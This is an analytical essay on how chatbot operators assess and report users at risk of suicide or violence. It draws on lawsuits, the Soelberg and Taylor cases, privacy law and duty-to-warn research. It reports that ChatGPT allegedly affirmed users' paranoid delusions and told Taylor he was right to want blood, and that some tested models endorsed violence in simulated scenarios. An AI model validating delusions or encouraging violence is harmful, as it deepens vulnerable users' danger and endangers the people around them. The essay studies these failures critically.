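Some studies find much more overlap. *The Co-occurrence of Self-Harm and Aggression* cites a review in which most studies found that more than 20% of people who had self-harmed had also been aggressive. The highest figure was 74%. However, aggression can be much less serious than violent crime, and some of the samples came from psychiatric or forensic services. *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Risk of Subsequently Engaging in Self-Harm and Violence* cites one study in which 2.9% of adolescents had both self-harmed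 and committed a violent crime, and another in which 11% of male prisoners had harmed both themselves and others. It also notes that young people who harm both themselves and others are far more likely to die before 35 from external causes, especially accidental poisoning. A user with a history of both kinds of harm may therefore need medical help at least as urgently as one who has only self-harmed.

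A suicidal statement alone is no reason to suspect a user of planning violence. Treating it as one would add to the stigma that already keeps people from asking for help, and users who learned of the practice would have another reason to stay silent. The statement is still a reason to ask about aggression. Karolinska Institutet (2017) quotes Sahlin as recommending that clinicians ask people who self-harm about aggression towards others, and aggressive people about self-harm. An assistant can ask the same questions without reporting anybody.

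### Stein-Erik Soelberg

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* dates the deaths to 3 August 2025. Police found the bodies two days later, after a neighbour asked for a welfare check.

Soelberg had posted hours of video of his conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that in these videos the chatbot told him he wasn't mentally ill, agreed that people were conspiring against him and said he had a divine purpose. In a lawsuit, the bank that represents his mother's estate also alleges that ChatGPT called a blinking printer in her home office a surveillance device. It alleges that when Soelberg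 wrote that she and a friend had tried to poison him, the chatbot treated this as part of an assassination attempt.

OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but did not address the merits of the claims. The estate says the company has declined to hand over the full chats. The public chats contain no specific discussion of him killing himself or his mother, so software looking for stated intent to harm himself or others might have found nothing.

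There were also less direct signs that Soelberg was suicidal. His own estate is also suing, and its law firm, Hagens Berman, says he had shown "suicidal actions" after his mental health began to decline in 2018. OpenAI would have known about these only if he had mentioned them. The bank alleges that he hoped to reunite with the chatbot in an "afterlife". If he told ChatGPT this, the message belonged on the self-harm route, even if he never used the word suicide.

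The sign that he might become violent was his belief that someone he lived with was trying to kill him. A filter for threats would miss this, probably because he wrote as a victim. A threat assessor would want to know whether he felt he had to defend himself. Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man's Delusions* reports that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT had identified not only his mother but also a delivery driver, police officers and a woman he had dated once as enemies. Before August, a reviewer might therefore not have known who was most at risk.

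A call to the police months earlier would have been hard to justify because he had not stated any intent to harm himself or others. The more obvious steps were for the assistant to stop confirming his beliefs and urge him to see a doctor, and for a person to review the account. Those steps would have addressed the risk both to him and to others without requiring anyone to predict whom he would harm.

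The courts have had to consider whether Soelberg's suicide and his violence towards Adams arose from the same risk. According to the Daily Journal (2026), the mother's case in state court centres on the killing, and the son's case in federal court centres on his suicide. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case, arguing that the two cases were so similar, but he refused on 13 April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as writing that the risk OpenAI knew of "may not be the same risk" for Soelberg's violence towards himself as for his violence towards Adams. A state court order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), groups the mother's case with lawsuits over users' own suicides, such as the one by Adam Raine's parents.

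Seeborg was deciding only whether one case would settle the other, but his distinction is also useful to companies that run chatbots. A company could have ample warning that a user may attempt suicide and little warning that the user may harm someone else, or the reverse. It should therefore assess the two risks separately, even when both come from the same delusion.

### Alexander Taylor

Alexander Taylor, 35, lived with his father, Kent, in Port St. Lucie, Florida, and had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. In early 2025 he became attached to a ChatGPT persona he called Juliet. According to his father's account in WPTV's *Port St. Lucie father warns of AI concerns after son's deadly encounter*, Juliet told Taylor in mid-April that "they" were killing her and asked him to take revenge. He mourned her as though a person had died.

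*ChatGPT Encouraged Man as He Swore to Kill Sam Altman* (Al-Sibai) summarises Taylor's ChatGPT transcripts, which Rolling Stone obtained. Taylor came to believe that OpenAI had killed Juliet and wrote that he wanted to kill Altman, its chief executive. ChatGPT told him, "You should want blood. You're not wrong." He had stopped taking his psychiatric medication, and his father didn't know.

On 25 April the two men argued about the chatbots, and Taylor punched his father, who called 911. According to Suggest, Taylor then picked up a knife and said he would make the police kill him, and his father called again to warn them. While waiting for the police, Taylor wrote to ChatGPT that he was "dying today" and would make the officers shoot him. ChatGPT replied with crisis resources. When the officers arrived, Taylor charged at them, and they shot and killed him.

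Kent Taylor says the police sent no crisis team and made no attempt to calm his son. The police chief said the officers had no time to plan a less-than-lethal response and maintains that the shooting was justified.

The first clear signs fell under the procedures for violence toward others. For days, Taylor had used OpenAI's product to write about killing named people at the company, and OpenAI could have warned them without help from the police. It is not publicly known whether its systems flagged him. He made a clear suicidal statement only at the very end. A crisis line was the right response under the self-harm rules, but by then it was almost useless. A call from OpenAI to emergency services would also have added little, because Taylor's father had already told the dispatcher what his son intended.

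The best chance to intervene came earlier, but reporting Taylor only as a man threatening executives would have been risky, because it could have brought armed officers to someone in acute grief who was off his medication. A report that also mentioned his delusions and bereavement would have given the police a reason to send mental health staff. They might not have done so, since his father's warning on the day didn't bring a crisis team.

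Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later used the Taylor case and 17 others to test chatbots in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*. They wrote 2,160 scenarios in which a user's condition worsens in stages and ran each with four models. A fifth model judged whether each reply made harm more or less likely. Excluding neutral replies, the fifth model judged that 65.9% of replies in the suicide scenarios made harm less likely, compared with 45.3% in the homicide scenarios.

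In one scenario modelled on Taylor, a 16-year-old girl believes a company has killed her AI companion and shoves her father into a table. GPT-5 improved the situation, while the other three models either endorsed the violence or refused to engage. A refusal doesn't help her attack anyone, but it leaves a grieving and frightened teenager alone with the father she has just hurt.

GPT-5 did much better than the other models overall, but the judge was a smaller version of GPT-5, which may have biased the results in GPT-5's favour. The simulated users followed a script, so even a good reply could not calm them down. The models tested are now more than a year old. The test is better evidence of weaker models handling violent users badly than of how current models perform.

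### One conversation, two systems

The choice of system can change what happens, as in this invented example. A man whose partner left him in the spring writes to an assistant on five days of one week. A *single-label system* gives each day's messages the one label that fits best and discards the previous label. A *two-risk system* scores the danger to him and the danger to others at every review, using 0 (no sign), 1 (ideation), 2 (intent) or 3 (a plan, or part of one), and keeps earlier flags for 30 days.

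| Day | What he writes | Single-label system | Two-risk system (self, others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | He can't see the point of going on without her and wishes he wouldn't wake up | Self-harm: crisis line | 1, 0: crisis line and a question about suicide |
| Tuesday | He has decided to die and has written goodbye letters | Self-harm: crisis line, alert to any trusted contact | 2, 0: the same, and a question about whether anyone else is in danger |
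| Thursday | She did this to him, and he keeps picturing her being afraid | Relationship trouble: sympathetic advice | 2, 1: human review that day |
| Friday | He asks how to find her new address | Privacy: refusal | 2, 2: urgent review, possible report to a police threat assessment team |
| Saturday | After tomorrow, neither of them will have to live with this | Self-harm or violence, depending on the wording | 3, 3: emergency call that describes both dangers |

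The two systems barely differ until Thursday, when the man stops writing about death and the single-label system no longer detects any danger. It treats his anger as part of an ordinary break-up and his question on Friday as a request for private information. The two-risk system still has Tuesday's letters on file, so a reviewer reads his anger as coming from someone who has decided to die and who blames a particular woman.

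If the software can apply only one label, it could classify Saturday's message as either self-harm or violence. If it labels the message self-harm, the man gets a crisis line and, under a policy like OpenAI's, nobody tells the police about the woman. If it labels the message violence, staff may close his account and report a threat without mentioning the letters. In both cases, the first human review for violence comes on Saturday at the earliest, with perhaps a day left.

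Friday is the hardest day to judge. He hasn't threatened her, and he might want the address so that he can return her things. A careful reviewer could have the assistant ask why he wants it before reporting anything. But a recent separation, a decision to die and an attempt to find her are together serious enough for a threat assessment team to review, starting with any record of domestic violence.

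Real systems fall between these two. OpenAI's reviewers read the surrounding conversation, and its safety summaries carry some warning signs into later chats. The company hasn't said whether a summary about suicide leads its staff to review a later hint of violence sooner.

The man may also have named his partner as his trusted contact before she left, and forgotten to remove her. Under either system, Tuesday's alert would then go to her with a request to check on him, and she might drive over. By Thursday the operator of the two-risk system has grounds to stop sending her alerts. Because the operator already has her contact details, a reviewer can also warn her directly not to go alone. Parents who receive alerts may be in danger too. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge killed her mother first, so staff should check a teenager's messages for anger at a parent before alerting that parent.

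### What the two-risk system costs

The number of extra reviews depends on how many people flagged for suicide also write angrily about someone. In the earlier example of an operator with 100 million users, the classifier flagged 1,133,500 of them for suicide in a week, 135,000 correctly. If 5% of those flagged also wrote angrily about a particular person, the two-risk system would send about 56,700 more conversations to reviewers. At five minutes each, these would occupy around 120 full-time staff.

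Suppose also that a fifth of the 1,000 users with real violent intent are in that group. One review in 283 would then find a true case, compared with one in 1,112 for the violence classifier alone. Both added figures are invented, and if 10% of flagged users were angry with someone, the rate of true cases would halve. The combination is a better reason to read a conversation than the violence flag alone, but it is far too weak to justify calling the police without further evidence.

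Keeping the flags also puts users' privacy at risk. At that weekly rate, a 30-day memory would hold suicide flags on up to 4.9 million people, and about 88% of the flags would be wrong. The total would be lower if the classifier flagged the same people every week. Anyone who stole these records, or obtained them with a court order, would have a list of people flagged as suicidal.

An old flag can also mislead a reviewer. Somebody who was suicidal on the 1st and complains about an ex on the 25th may just be recovering and getting angry. The system should use a suicide flag to set how soon a reviewer reads a new message, but never as evidence of violent intent. The violence score should rise only when the user writes something about another person. Reviewers should be able to lower either score if they record a reason, and flags should expire unless new signs appear.

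### When the two routes conflict

By Friday, the man in the example falls under both OpenAI's rule against quitting a conversation about suicide and its newer rule on ending chats about violence.

Protecting somebody from an attack that may come within hours should take priority over the user's privacy and keeping his trust. The operator should make the emergency call on Saturday even if he would never use the assistant again. It can keep the chat open while responders are on their way, since a calm conversation could keep him at home, whereas a sudden ban might make him realize that somebody has reported him.

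Closing the account and refusing to help both stop the assistant from helping with an attack. A ban adds protection against an assistant that doesn't reliably refuse, like the one that told Taylor he was right to want blood.

For someone who is also suicidal, though, a ban can remove their only confidant. It presumably also ends the trusted contact alerts, since those depend on messages in the account. The operator can no longer see whether the person is getting worse, unless that person returns under another name, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. No public study seems to have measured how many users harm themselves after a ban, so an operator can't assume the number is negligible.

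A restricted account would often be better than a ban. The assistant would keep talking about how the user feels and who could help, but would refuse to role-play, search for people or give any other practical help with an attack, and a reviewer would check the account daily. Even this could go wrong for someone like Taylor, because removing Juliet's persona would have repeated the loss he was grieving, and he might have taken it as proof that OpenAI was persecuting him. The operator would need to explain the change plainly while trying to bring in a relative or clinician.

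A full ban is sometimes still the right response. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports her claim that he used it to write fake clinical reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that he had recently left a mental health facility, and that a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May.

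People are at unusually high risk of suicide in the weeks after they leave psychiatric care, so the lock may have harmed him. But she says he used the assistant to carry out the harassment, and he had a specific target who was asking for protection. An operator that closes an account in such a case can still send the user a crisis line number and the name of a person to contact. It can also tell the police, or his clinicians if it knows who they are, that he may be a danger to himself as well as to others.

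## Privacy and the case for and against treating the two differently

OpenAI says it does not report suicidal adults to the police because it wants to protect their privacy, but a report about violence breaches privacy just as much. People who defend treating the two differently add that the possible victim of violence never agreed to the risk, and that adults have some authority over their own lives. They also argue that police visits can injure people in crisis, and that fear of being reported stops others from seeking help.

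### The victim's consent and the user's authority

*The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) bases a therapist's duty on an identifiable person's moral right to avoid a preventable death or serious injury. Because the therapist knows of the danger and can act, the possible victim has a claim on the therapist. In the invented example, the brother-in-law can't stay away from his attacker or lock his door, because he doesn't know he is in danger.

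That is a good reason to protect the brother-in-law, but not to do less for the suicidal user. Protecting the brother-in-law also puts other people at risk without their consent, because an operator may report a harmless user by mistake and prompt a police visit. Violence alerts are probably wrong more often than suicide alerts.

The argument that people have authority over their own lives starts from the fact that adults can refuse life-saving surgery. Some countries also let seriously ill people end their lives with a doctor's help. But assisted-dying laws typically require doctors to confirm that the wish is voluntary and lasting, which nobody can do from one message. American states let clinicians briefly detain people who are a danger to themselves, so the law there doesn't treat a wish to die as final either. The argument works better as a reason to limit force. It supports asking users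 what they want and trying the mildest step first, as the 988 Lifeline does, but it gives much less support to a rule against calling anyone even when an attempt has begun.

### What happens when the police arrive

The Washington Post counted more than 10,000 people whom American police shot dead between 2015 and 2024, and about one in five had shown signs of mental illness. Ayobami Laniyonu and Phillip Atiba Goff (2021) estimated from the records of nine American police departments that police were 11.6 times as likely to use force on people with serious mental illness as on other people. People with serious mental illness were also 10.7 times as likely to be injured. Both risks are higher partly because this group meets the police more often. Neither source gives the risk of a single welfare check, which would require a national count of the checks to calculate.

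A police visit can also end in involuntary hospitalisation. Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy (2025) studied such hospitalisations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where some doctors commit patients much more readily than others. Among patients whom some doctors would have committed and others would not, being committed nearly doubled both the chance of being charged with a violent crime and the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months. The result doesn't apply to patients whom every doctor would have committed, but an operator working from text alone would probably send the police to many borderline cases.

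A police visit can endanger a user reported for self-harm as well as one reported for violence. The risk is probably greater for the user reported for violence, because officers who expect a killer may be quicker to shoot than officers who expect someone in despair. However, visiting that user may also save someone else.

Teams without police officers reduce the risk for some suicidal people. Denver's STAR programme sends a mental health clinician and a paramedic to certain emergency calls. In its first six months it answered 748 calls, none of which led to an arrest. Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne (2022) found that reports of the minor crimes the programme targeted fell by 34% in the areas it served, with no detectable change in serious crime. But STAR didn't take calls that involved weapons, threats or violence, so its record is weak evidence of what would happen if such a team visited the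 man who threatens his brother-in-law.

If a city has a team like this, an operator could ask for it instead of sending armed officers to a suicidal user, which makes the argument from police violence much weaker. Many places have no such team, and where one exists, a dispatcher may still send the police. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Washington, DC, in 2023 because the city mainly sends police officers to mental health emergencies but medical staff to physical ones. The National Alliance on Mental Illness, a patients' and families' organisation, also wants a mental health response to such calls, with as little police involvement as possible. Both positions are about who should respond, and neither rules out asking for help.

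### Whether the fear of a report keeps people silent

American states adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times after *Tarasoff*, and some adopted none. The economist Griffin Edwards used this variation to test whether the laws save lives.

#### The homicide study

Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, used state homicide rates from death certificates for 1981 to 2003. During those years about 80% of the states changed their law in some way. Edwards sorted the laws into mandatory ones, which require a therapist to act on a serious threat, and discretionary ones, which only permit it. In simplified form, the model is:

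log of homicide rate = *α* × mandatory + *β* × discretionary + controls + state effect + year effect + error

"Mandatory" equals 1 in a state and year with a mandatory law and 0 otherwise. "Discretionary" is coded the same way. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana and Vermont, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole country. Edwards also allowed each state its own trend. The controls include unemployment, police spending, the beer tax, cocaine arrests, suicide rates and the number of psychologists. *α* is the change in a state's homicides after it adopted a mandatory law, compared with what would be expected from the other variables.

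Homicides rose by about 5% under mandatory duty-to-warn laws, or about 39 more deaths per state per year. Discretionary laws had no significant effect. The published version, *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014), reports the same 5% increase, or 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people. Edwards suggests that patients hide violent thoughts or avoid treatment, and that therapists avoid dangerous patients or avoid discussing violence.

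Several checks were consistent with the laws causing the effect. The estimated effect was around seven percentage points larger when Edwards excluded killings by strangers, which a warning to an identifiable victim would seldom concern. Laws a state had not yet passed didn't predict its current homicides. When Edwards ran the model on car theft, larceny and robbery, only three of 30 estimates were significant at the 10% level, the number expected by chance.

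The size of the effect is still hard to believe. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share were similar, killings by patients would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. Edwards replies that the laws also affect people who stay out of treatment, so the relevant group is larger than current patients. That may be right, but the data don't show who the additional killers were or whether any had ever seen a therapist.

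How to classify the laws is also disputable. Working from Edwards's survey, Johnson and colleagues put 33 states in the mandatory category, whereas an earlier survey had counted only 27. The surveys differ in how they classify states where a court has only indicated that it would follow *Tarasoff*. Many therapists also misunderstand the law. In one survey that Johnson and colleagues describe, 76% of psychologists chose the wrong description of their own state's law. If therapists in mandatory and discretionary states hold much the same mistaken beliefs, it is hard to see why only the mandatory laws would change what they do.

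Many states also passed their laws in the late 1980s, when crack cocaine was spreading and homicides were rising. Edwards had federal figures on cocaine arrests only from 1993 and used drug deaths for the earlier years, so the controls may have missed part of the epidemic. Econometricians have since shown that models of this type can give misleading averages when places adopt a policy in different years and its effect changes over time. A newer method might confirm the 5% estimate or eliminate it. For now, the study is a reason to doubt that a duty to report saves lives overall, but only weak evidence that it increases deaths.

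#### The suicide study

Edwards (2013), in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, found that states with duty to warn laws had about 9% more teenage suicides, but adult suicides didn't change. Edwards used teenage suicides to measure how the threat of a report changes the relationship between patient and therapist, and adult suicides to measure the laws' wider effect on mental health services.

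The result is surprising because *Tarasoff* laws concern threats to other people. If it is correct, rules about violence can also discourage people who are only a danger to themselves from confiding in a therapist, perhaps because a teenager hears that therapists report things but doesn't learn which things. ChatGPT users could make the same mistake. A user who reads about the Florida woman whom Anthropic reported to the police may conclude that any dark message, including one about suicide, could lead to a police visit. An operator would then gain little trust by keeping suicidal conversations private unless it also explained the rule.

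But adults would presumably react to the threat of a report too, and their suicides didn't rise. Far fewer teenagers than adults die by suicide, so a state's teenage rate can jump from one year to the next by chance. The national teenage rate also rose during the 1980s and fell from the mid-1990s, around the time many states were changing their laws. A single estimate for one age group needs a second study before it guides policy.

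#### What therapists and patients report

Many therapists believe that patients hold back. Edwards cites a 1978 survey in which 25% of therapists noticed that patients were more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts after *Tarasoff*, and a 1993 survey in which 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive subjects. Edwards points out that therapists had a reason to exaggerate because they disliked the liability. In another survey, psychologists were 30% more likely to commit patients to hospital after the ruling, but the research that Washington's judges relied on in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* found no increase.

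Patients are a better source on why they don't seek help. Marvin Swartz, Jeffrey Swanson and Michael Hannon (2003) interviewed 104 people with schizophrenia and related disorders, and 36% said that fear of forced treatment had at some time kept them from seeking help. In a 2023 poll, a similar share of American adults worried that calling 988 would bring law enforcement, though some of them may have sought help despite that worry.

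How a professional handles the report may matter as much as the rule. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which therapists who discussed a warning with the patient first said it had either helped the relationship or made no difference, while warnings they hadn't discussed damaged it. Therapists may choose to have that discussion with calmer patients, which would make it look more useful than it is. OpenAI follows this approach when it tells a user that it may alert a trusted contact. Telling a user before a police referral would be riskier, but an operator could explain its rule to all users before any of them makes a threat.

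Whether sending help to suicidal users saves lives overall depends on how many users would stop mentioning suicide because of the policy and how many deaths confiding in the assistant prevents by itself, both of which are unknown. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 of an operator's suicidal users would die without help, and that confiding in the assistant prevents one death in ten. If all of them confide in it, 100 survive. If the operator also sends help in the worst cases, and this prevents another one death in 20, 150 survive. But if the policy leads a third of these users to stop mentioning suicide, only 100 survive, the same number as without the policy. If confiding in the assistant prevents only one death in 100, five-sixths of them could stop mentioning suicide before the policy led to more deaths than it prevented.

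The case for leaving suicidal users alone therefore depends on how well the assistant replies. In the SAFE-Teen tests, chatbots failed to respond properly to about half of teenagers' hints about suicide, which doesn't suggest that the conversations prevent many deaths. Operators could study the other unknown themselves by comparing how often users mentioned suicide before and after a widely reported arrest, although a fall could have other causes.

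### The larger number of suicides

The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimates that there were 458,000 intentional homicides that year. The United States had about 49,000 suicides and 23,000 homicides in 2023, and homicides there have fallen since. England and Wales have about ten suicides for every homicide. Mexico is among the exceptions, with more than three homicides for every suicide.

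Suicide kills more people than homicide in most of a company's large markets, so a company that reports only threats to others ignores the more common cause of death. But that doesn't show that reporting suicidal users would prevent more deaths. That depends on how many deaths each report prevents, weighed against the harm it does, which nobody has measured for either kind of report. Most people who state an intention to die don't go on to kill themselves, and a needless visit can add to their distress.

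The best reason to step in is that suicidal crises often pass. In a 2002 review of 90 studies, David Owens, Judith Horrocks and Allan House found that between 0.5% and 2% of people who had harmed themselves died by suicide within a year, and more than 5% had done so after nine years. Someone who survives a crisis will therefore probably not die by suicide later. The argument from authority is also weaker because many people who meant to die no longer wish to a few days later.

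Timing limits what an operator can do. Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 people after a suicide attempt, and nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between first thinking of that attempt and making it. A reviewer who took an hour to respond would be too late for them. In such a short crisis, the assistant's next message matters more than whom the company calls. A report could still help people who name a time days away, like the user in the invented example.

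The last objection is about consistency. If OpenAI will break a confidence to protect someone the user intends to harm, critics can ask why privacy should come first when the user's own life is at stake. Doctors and lawyers also make exceptions to confidentiality, so an exception doesn't make a promise of privacy worthless. But a company that makes one has to justify which exceptions it allows, and saying that conversations are private doesn't explain that choice.

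OpenAI's choices are also less consistent than its statement about privacy suggests. It alerts parents to a teenager's suicidal thoughts. Its policy on emergency requests from law enforcement also allows it to disclose data to prevent death or serious physical injury "to a person", which includes the user. OpenAI may therefore help police who are already looking for a suicidal adult, though it doesn't contact them first. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to one of ten emergency requests, compared with 62 of 75 requests for the content of accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows that emergency requests rose to 28 in the next half-year. OpenAI doesn't say how many concerned suicide or why it disclosed so little. It may have found the requests unconvincing or been unable to find the accounts.

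### What privacy law permits

The main American statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. vLex's *18 U.S.C. § 2702 Voluntary Disclosure of Customer Communications Or Records* (2023) says that companies offering the public an electronic communication or remote computing service may not knowingly divulge the contents of the communications they hold. One exception, in the text on FindLaw, lets a provider give communications to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency could kill or seriously injure "any person" and that the disclosure can't wait. The official edition on GovInfo (2010) has the same wording, so operators have had this option for as long as chatbots like ChatGPT have existed.

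"Any person" includes the user, so the exception covers both of the invented messages. It permits a report but doesn't require one, and it extends only to communications that relate to the emergency, so an operator can't rely on it to hand over a user's full history. It also fits poorly with a danger that may be months away, like the one in Tumbler Ridge. An operator that wants to send an early report to a threat assessment team would need another legal ground for sharing the text.

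A neighbouring exception does favour reports about violence. It lets a provider give law enforcement the contents of a communication if it obtained them inadvertently and they appear to relate to a crime. This can cover threats against others but not suicide, which isn't a crime in the United States. However, a company that runs classifiers to find threats would have difficulty arguing that it found one inadvertently.

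The emergency exception doesn't cover a call to the user's sister, because she isn't a governmental entity. The user can consent to such a disclosure, as people do when they set up Trusted Contact, and OpenAI's alert leaves out the contents of the chat anyway. Whether the statute covers chatbots is also uncertain. Congress was thinking of services such as email, which carry messages between people, but a message to ChatGPT goes to the operator's own software. If the statute doesn't apply, operators are freer to disclose chats, which leaves users with less protection.

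European law also covers both kinds of danger. Article 6(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to use personal data when necessary to protect the vital interests of the person concerned or someone else. The accompanying explanation, reproduced in ISW Legal's *Recital 46 Vital Interests of the Data Subject*, limits these interests to ones essential for life. Britain kept the same rule after leaving the EU. *Vital interests compatibility condition*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains a newer British provision that also treats saving the life of the user or another individual as a compatible reason to reuse data a company already holds.

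The details of the European rules favour the suicidal user's privacy more than the American statute does. ICO's *Vital interests*, the regulator's main guidance, says an organisation can't rely on vital interests to use health data if the person is capable of consenting, even if that person refuses. "I'm going to end my life this weekend" is probably health data, while a threat to kill a brother-in-law usually isn't. Where one person's data may save another's life, the regulator suggests considering "legitimate interests", a basis that weighs the two people's interests against each other. European rules therefore offer some support for OpenAI's distinction, but only limited support, because someone in an acute crisis may be unable to consent and national laws may allow disclosure on other grounds.

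Vital interests are also a poor legal basis for scanning everyone's messages. *Vital Interests (Article 6(1)(d) GDPR)*, by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, says the provision is for acute individual cases, not permanent or routine processing. An operator could rely on it for a single report to an ambulance service but would need a different basis for the software that found the message.

| Question | US emergency exception | GDPR vital interests |
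|---|---|---|
| Whose life counts? | Any person's | The user's or anyone else's |
| Who can receive the data? | A governmental entity | No fixed list |
| Does it require a report? | No | No |
| What if a capable user refuses? | Refusal doesn't block disclosure | An operator can't use health data on this basis |

### Who reads the chats and how long they last

People other than safety reviewers also read ChatGPT conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked internal documents and real prompts to show that people read users' messages to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of the messages contain sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) notes a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that the company collecting the data must tell people about it. In Europe, OpenAI therefore can't leave that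 duty to the firms that employ the readers.

This weakens the claim that privacy prevents OpenAI from doing more for suicidal users. A contractor who reads a prompt to improve a model intrudes on the user without helping them. Still, a stranger reading a message and taking no action does much less harm than a police visit, so it is reasonable to permit such reading more often than police visits. A contractor may also come across a suicidal message by accident. The operator then needs a way for the contractor to pass the message to the safety team, whether or not the operator later tells anyone else.

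Companies differ in how long they keep messages. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to keep conversations for up to two years if they were flagged for breaking its rules, and to keep the scores from its classifiers for up to seven. OpenAI said that it removed deleted chats within 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason to keep them. But for several months in 2025, a federal court made OpenAI preserve deleted chats because newspapers suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence. A suicidal user who deleted a conversation that spring may not have known that a copy still existed.

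There is a case for keeping the two kinds of record for different lengths of time. A suicide flag soon goes out of date, while a violence flag can stay useful for longer because people may prepare an attack for months. But so many violence flags are wrong that keeping them longer makes sense only when a human reviewer has confirmed them. The operator could delete the rest as quickly as it deletes suicide flags.

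### Wrongful reports

*People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* (Al-Sibai) collects objections to OpenAI's August 2025 announcement. One is that someone could pose as another person, type threats into ChatGPT and get armed police sent to that person's home, which is known as swatting. An operator can make this harder by comparing the identity in the messages with the account's age, payment record and usual location. It should also tell the police how sure it is of who was typing. Fake suicide threats could be used in the same way if operators began to report those.

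The public defender Stephen Hardwick warned that an assistant that reports its users could expose the secrets of criminal defence lawyers' clients, because these lawyers often write about crimes. A reviewer who reads only the flagged passage might mistake a lawyer's account of a client's threat for a threat by the lawyer.

Critics also expect the reporting to spread. Technology companies have widened their surveillance before under pressure from governments and the public, and the blogger Charles McGuinness pointed to the cooperation with governments that Edward Snowden revealed. OpenAI's rules have already moved in that direction, since the company says it would now report the kind of account that it banned without reporting in June 2025. Ari Cohn of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, put some of the responsibility on the critics, arguing that lawsuits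 and press campaigns over unwell users had made such measures predictable. OpenAI had not answered Al-Sibai's questions when the article appeared.

Several critics saw a contradiction with Altman's call for conversations with ChatGPT to have the same privacy as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because therapists' confidentiality has exceptions for danger to others and to the patient. If OpenAI applied the comparison consistently, it would need an exception for suicidal users too.

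New York has tried treating the two dangers alike. Its SAFE Act of 2013 requires mental health professionals to report patients who are likely to seriously harm themselves or others, mainly so that the state can restrict their access to guns. A commentary by psychiatrists on MDedge reports that the law put about 75,000 people in a database. The governor said this had kept guns away from dangerously mentally ill people. The psychiatrists sympathised with the aim but criticised the law. The total shows how many people a word like "likely" can cover. Temporarily losing access to a gun may well save a suicidal person's life, and it harms a wrongly reported person less than a police raid would, but an operator that calls the police has no such mild measure to use.

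Police can also mishandle a report after they receive it. Johnson and colleagues describe a survey of police officers in Michigan and North Carolina from 1998 and 1999, in which 45% of stations had received a warning from a mental health professional about a dangerous patient. Only 24% of officers said their station had a policy on when and how to warn the possible victim. Police training may have improved since then, but a report from an AI company is harder to interpret than those warnings, which came from clinicians who had met the patient.

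Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, considers a company's failure to report the greater danger. Giansante compares AI companies with banks, which must report suspicious transactions, and with health professionals, and argues that companies left to set their own threshold for reporting will tend to do nothing. The comparison with banks is imperfect because a bank's report usually goes to a financial intelligence agency, where an analyst can set it aside without the customer noticing, whereas a report of imminent violence may bring police to the user's door within the hour. The comparison with health professionals is also imperfect, since Canada's leading case permitted a psychiatrist to warn but didn't require it.

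A strict duty could also encourage too many reports. In the survey that found most psychologists mistaken about their state's law, 41% wrongly believed they should warn the victim and the police even when the patient seemed unlikely to carry out the threat or the likelihood was uncertain. Courts rarely punish therapists for staying silent. Of 70 appeal rulings between 1985 and 2006 that Johnson and colleagues cite, 46 favoured the professional and only six favoured the plaintiff. An operator's lawyers might be as cautious as those psychologists, and software would spread the same mistake across millions of conversations.

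## What laws and courts now ask of operators

Operators themselves wrote most of the procedures described so far. California and New York now require some operators to act when a user mentions suicide or self-harm, but neither state's chatbot law covers threats against other people. A Canadian bill would cover both. People harmed by violent users have also sued, arguing that a company that knew of a danger should have reported it or built a safer chatbot.

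### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Bots used only for customer service or technical assistance are exempt. To offer a companion chatbot, an operator must maintain a protocol to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the operator must show a notice that refers them to a crisis service. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

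From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these notices they issued, and the office will post the figures. The count will be hard to interpret because one user could receive 50 notices, and a rise could mean more suicidal users or only a more sensitive classifier. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't require operators to report an error rate or what users did after seeing a notice.

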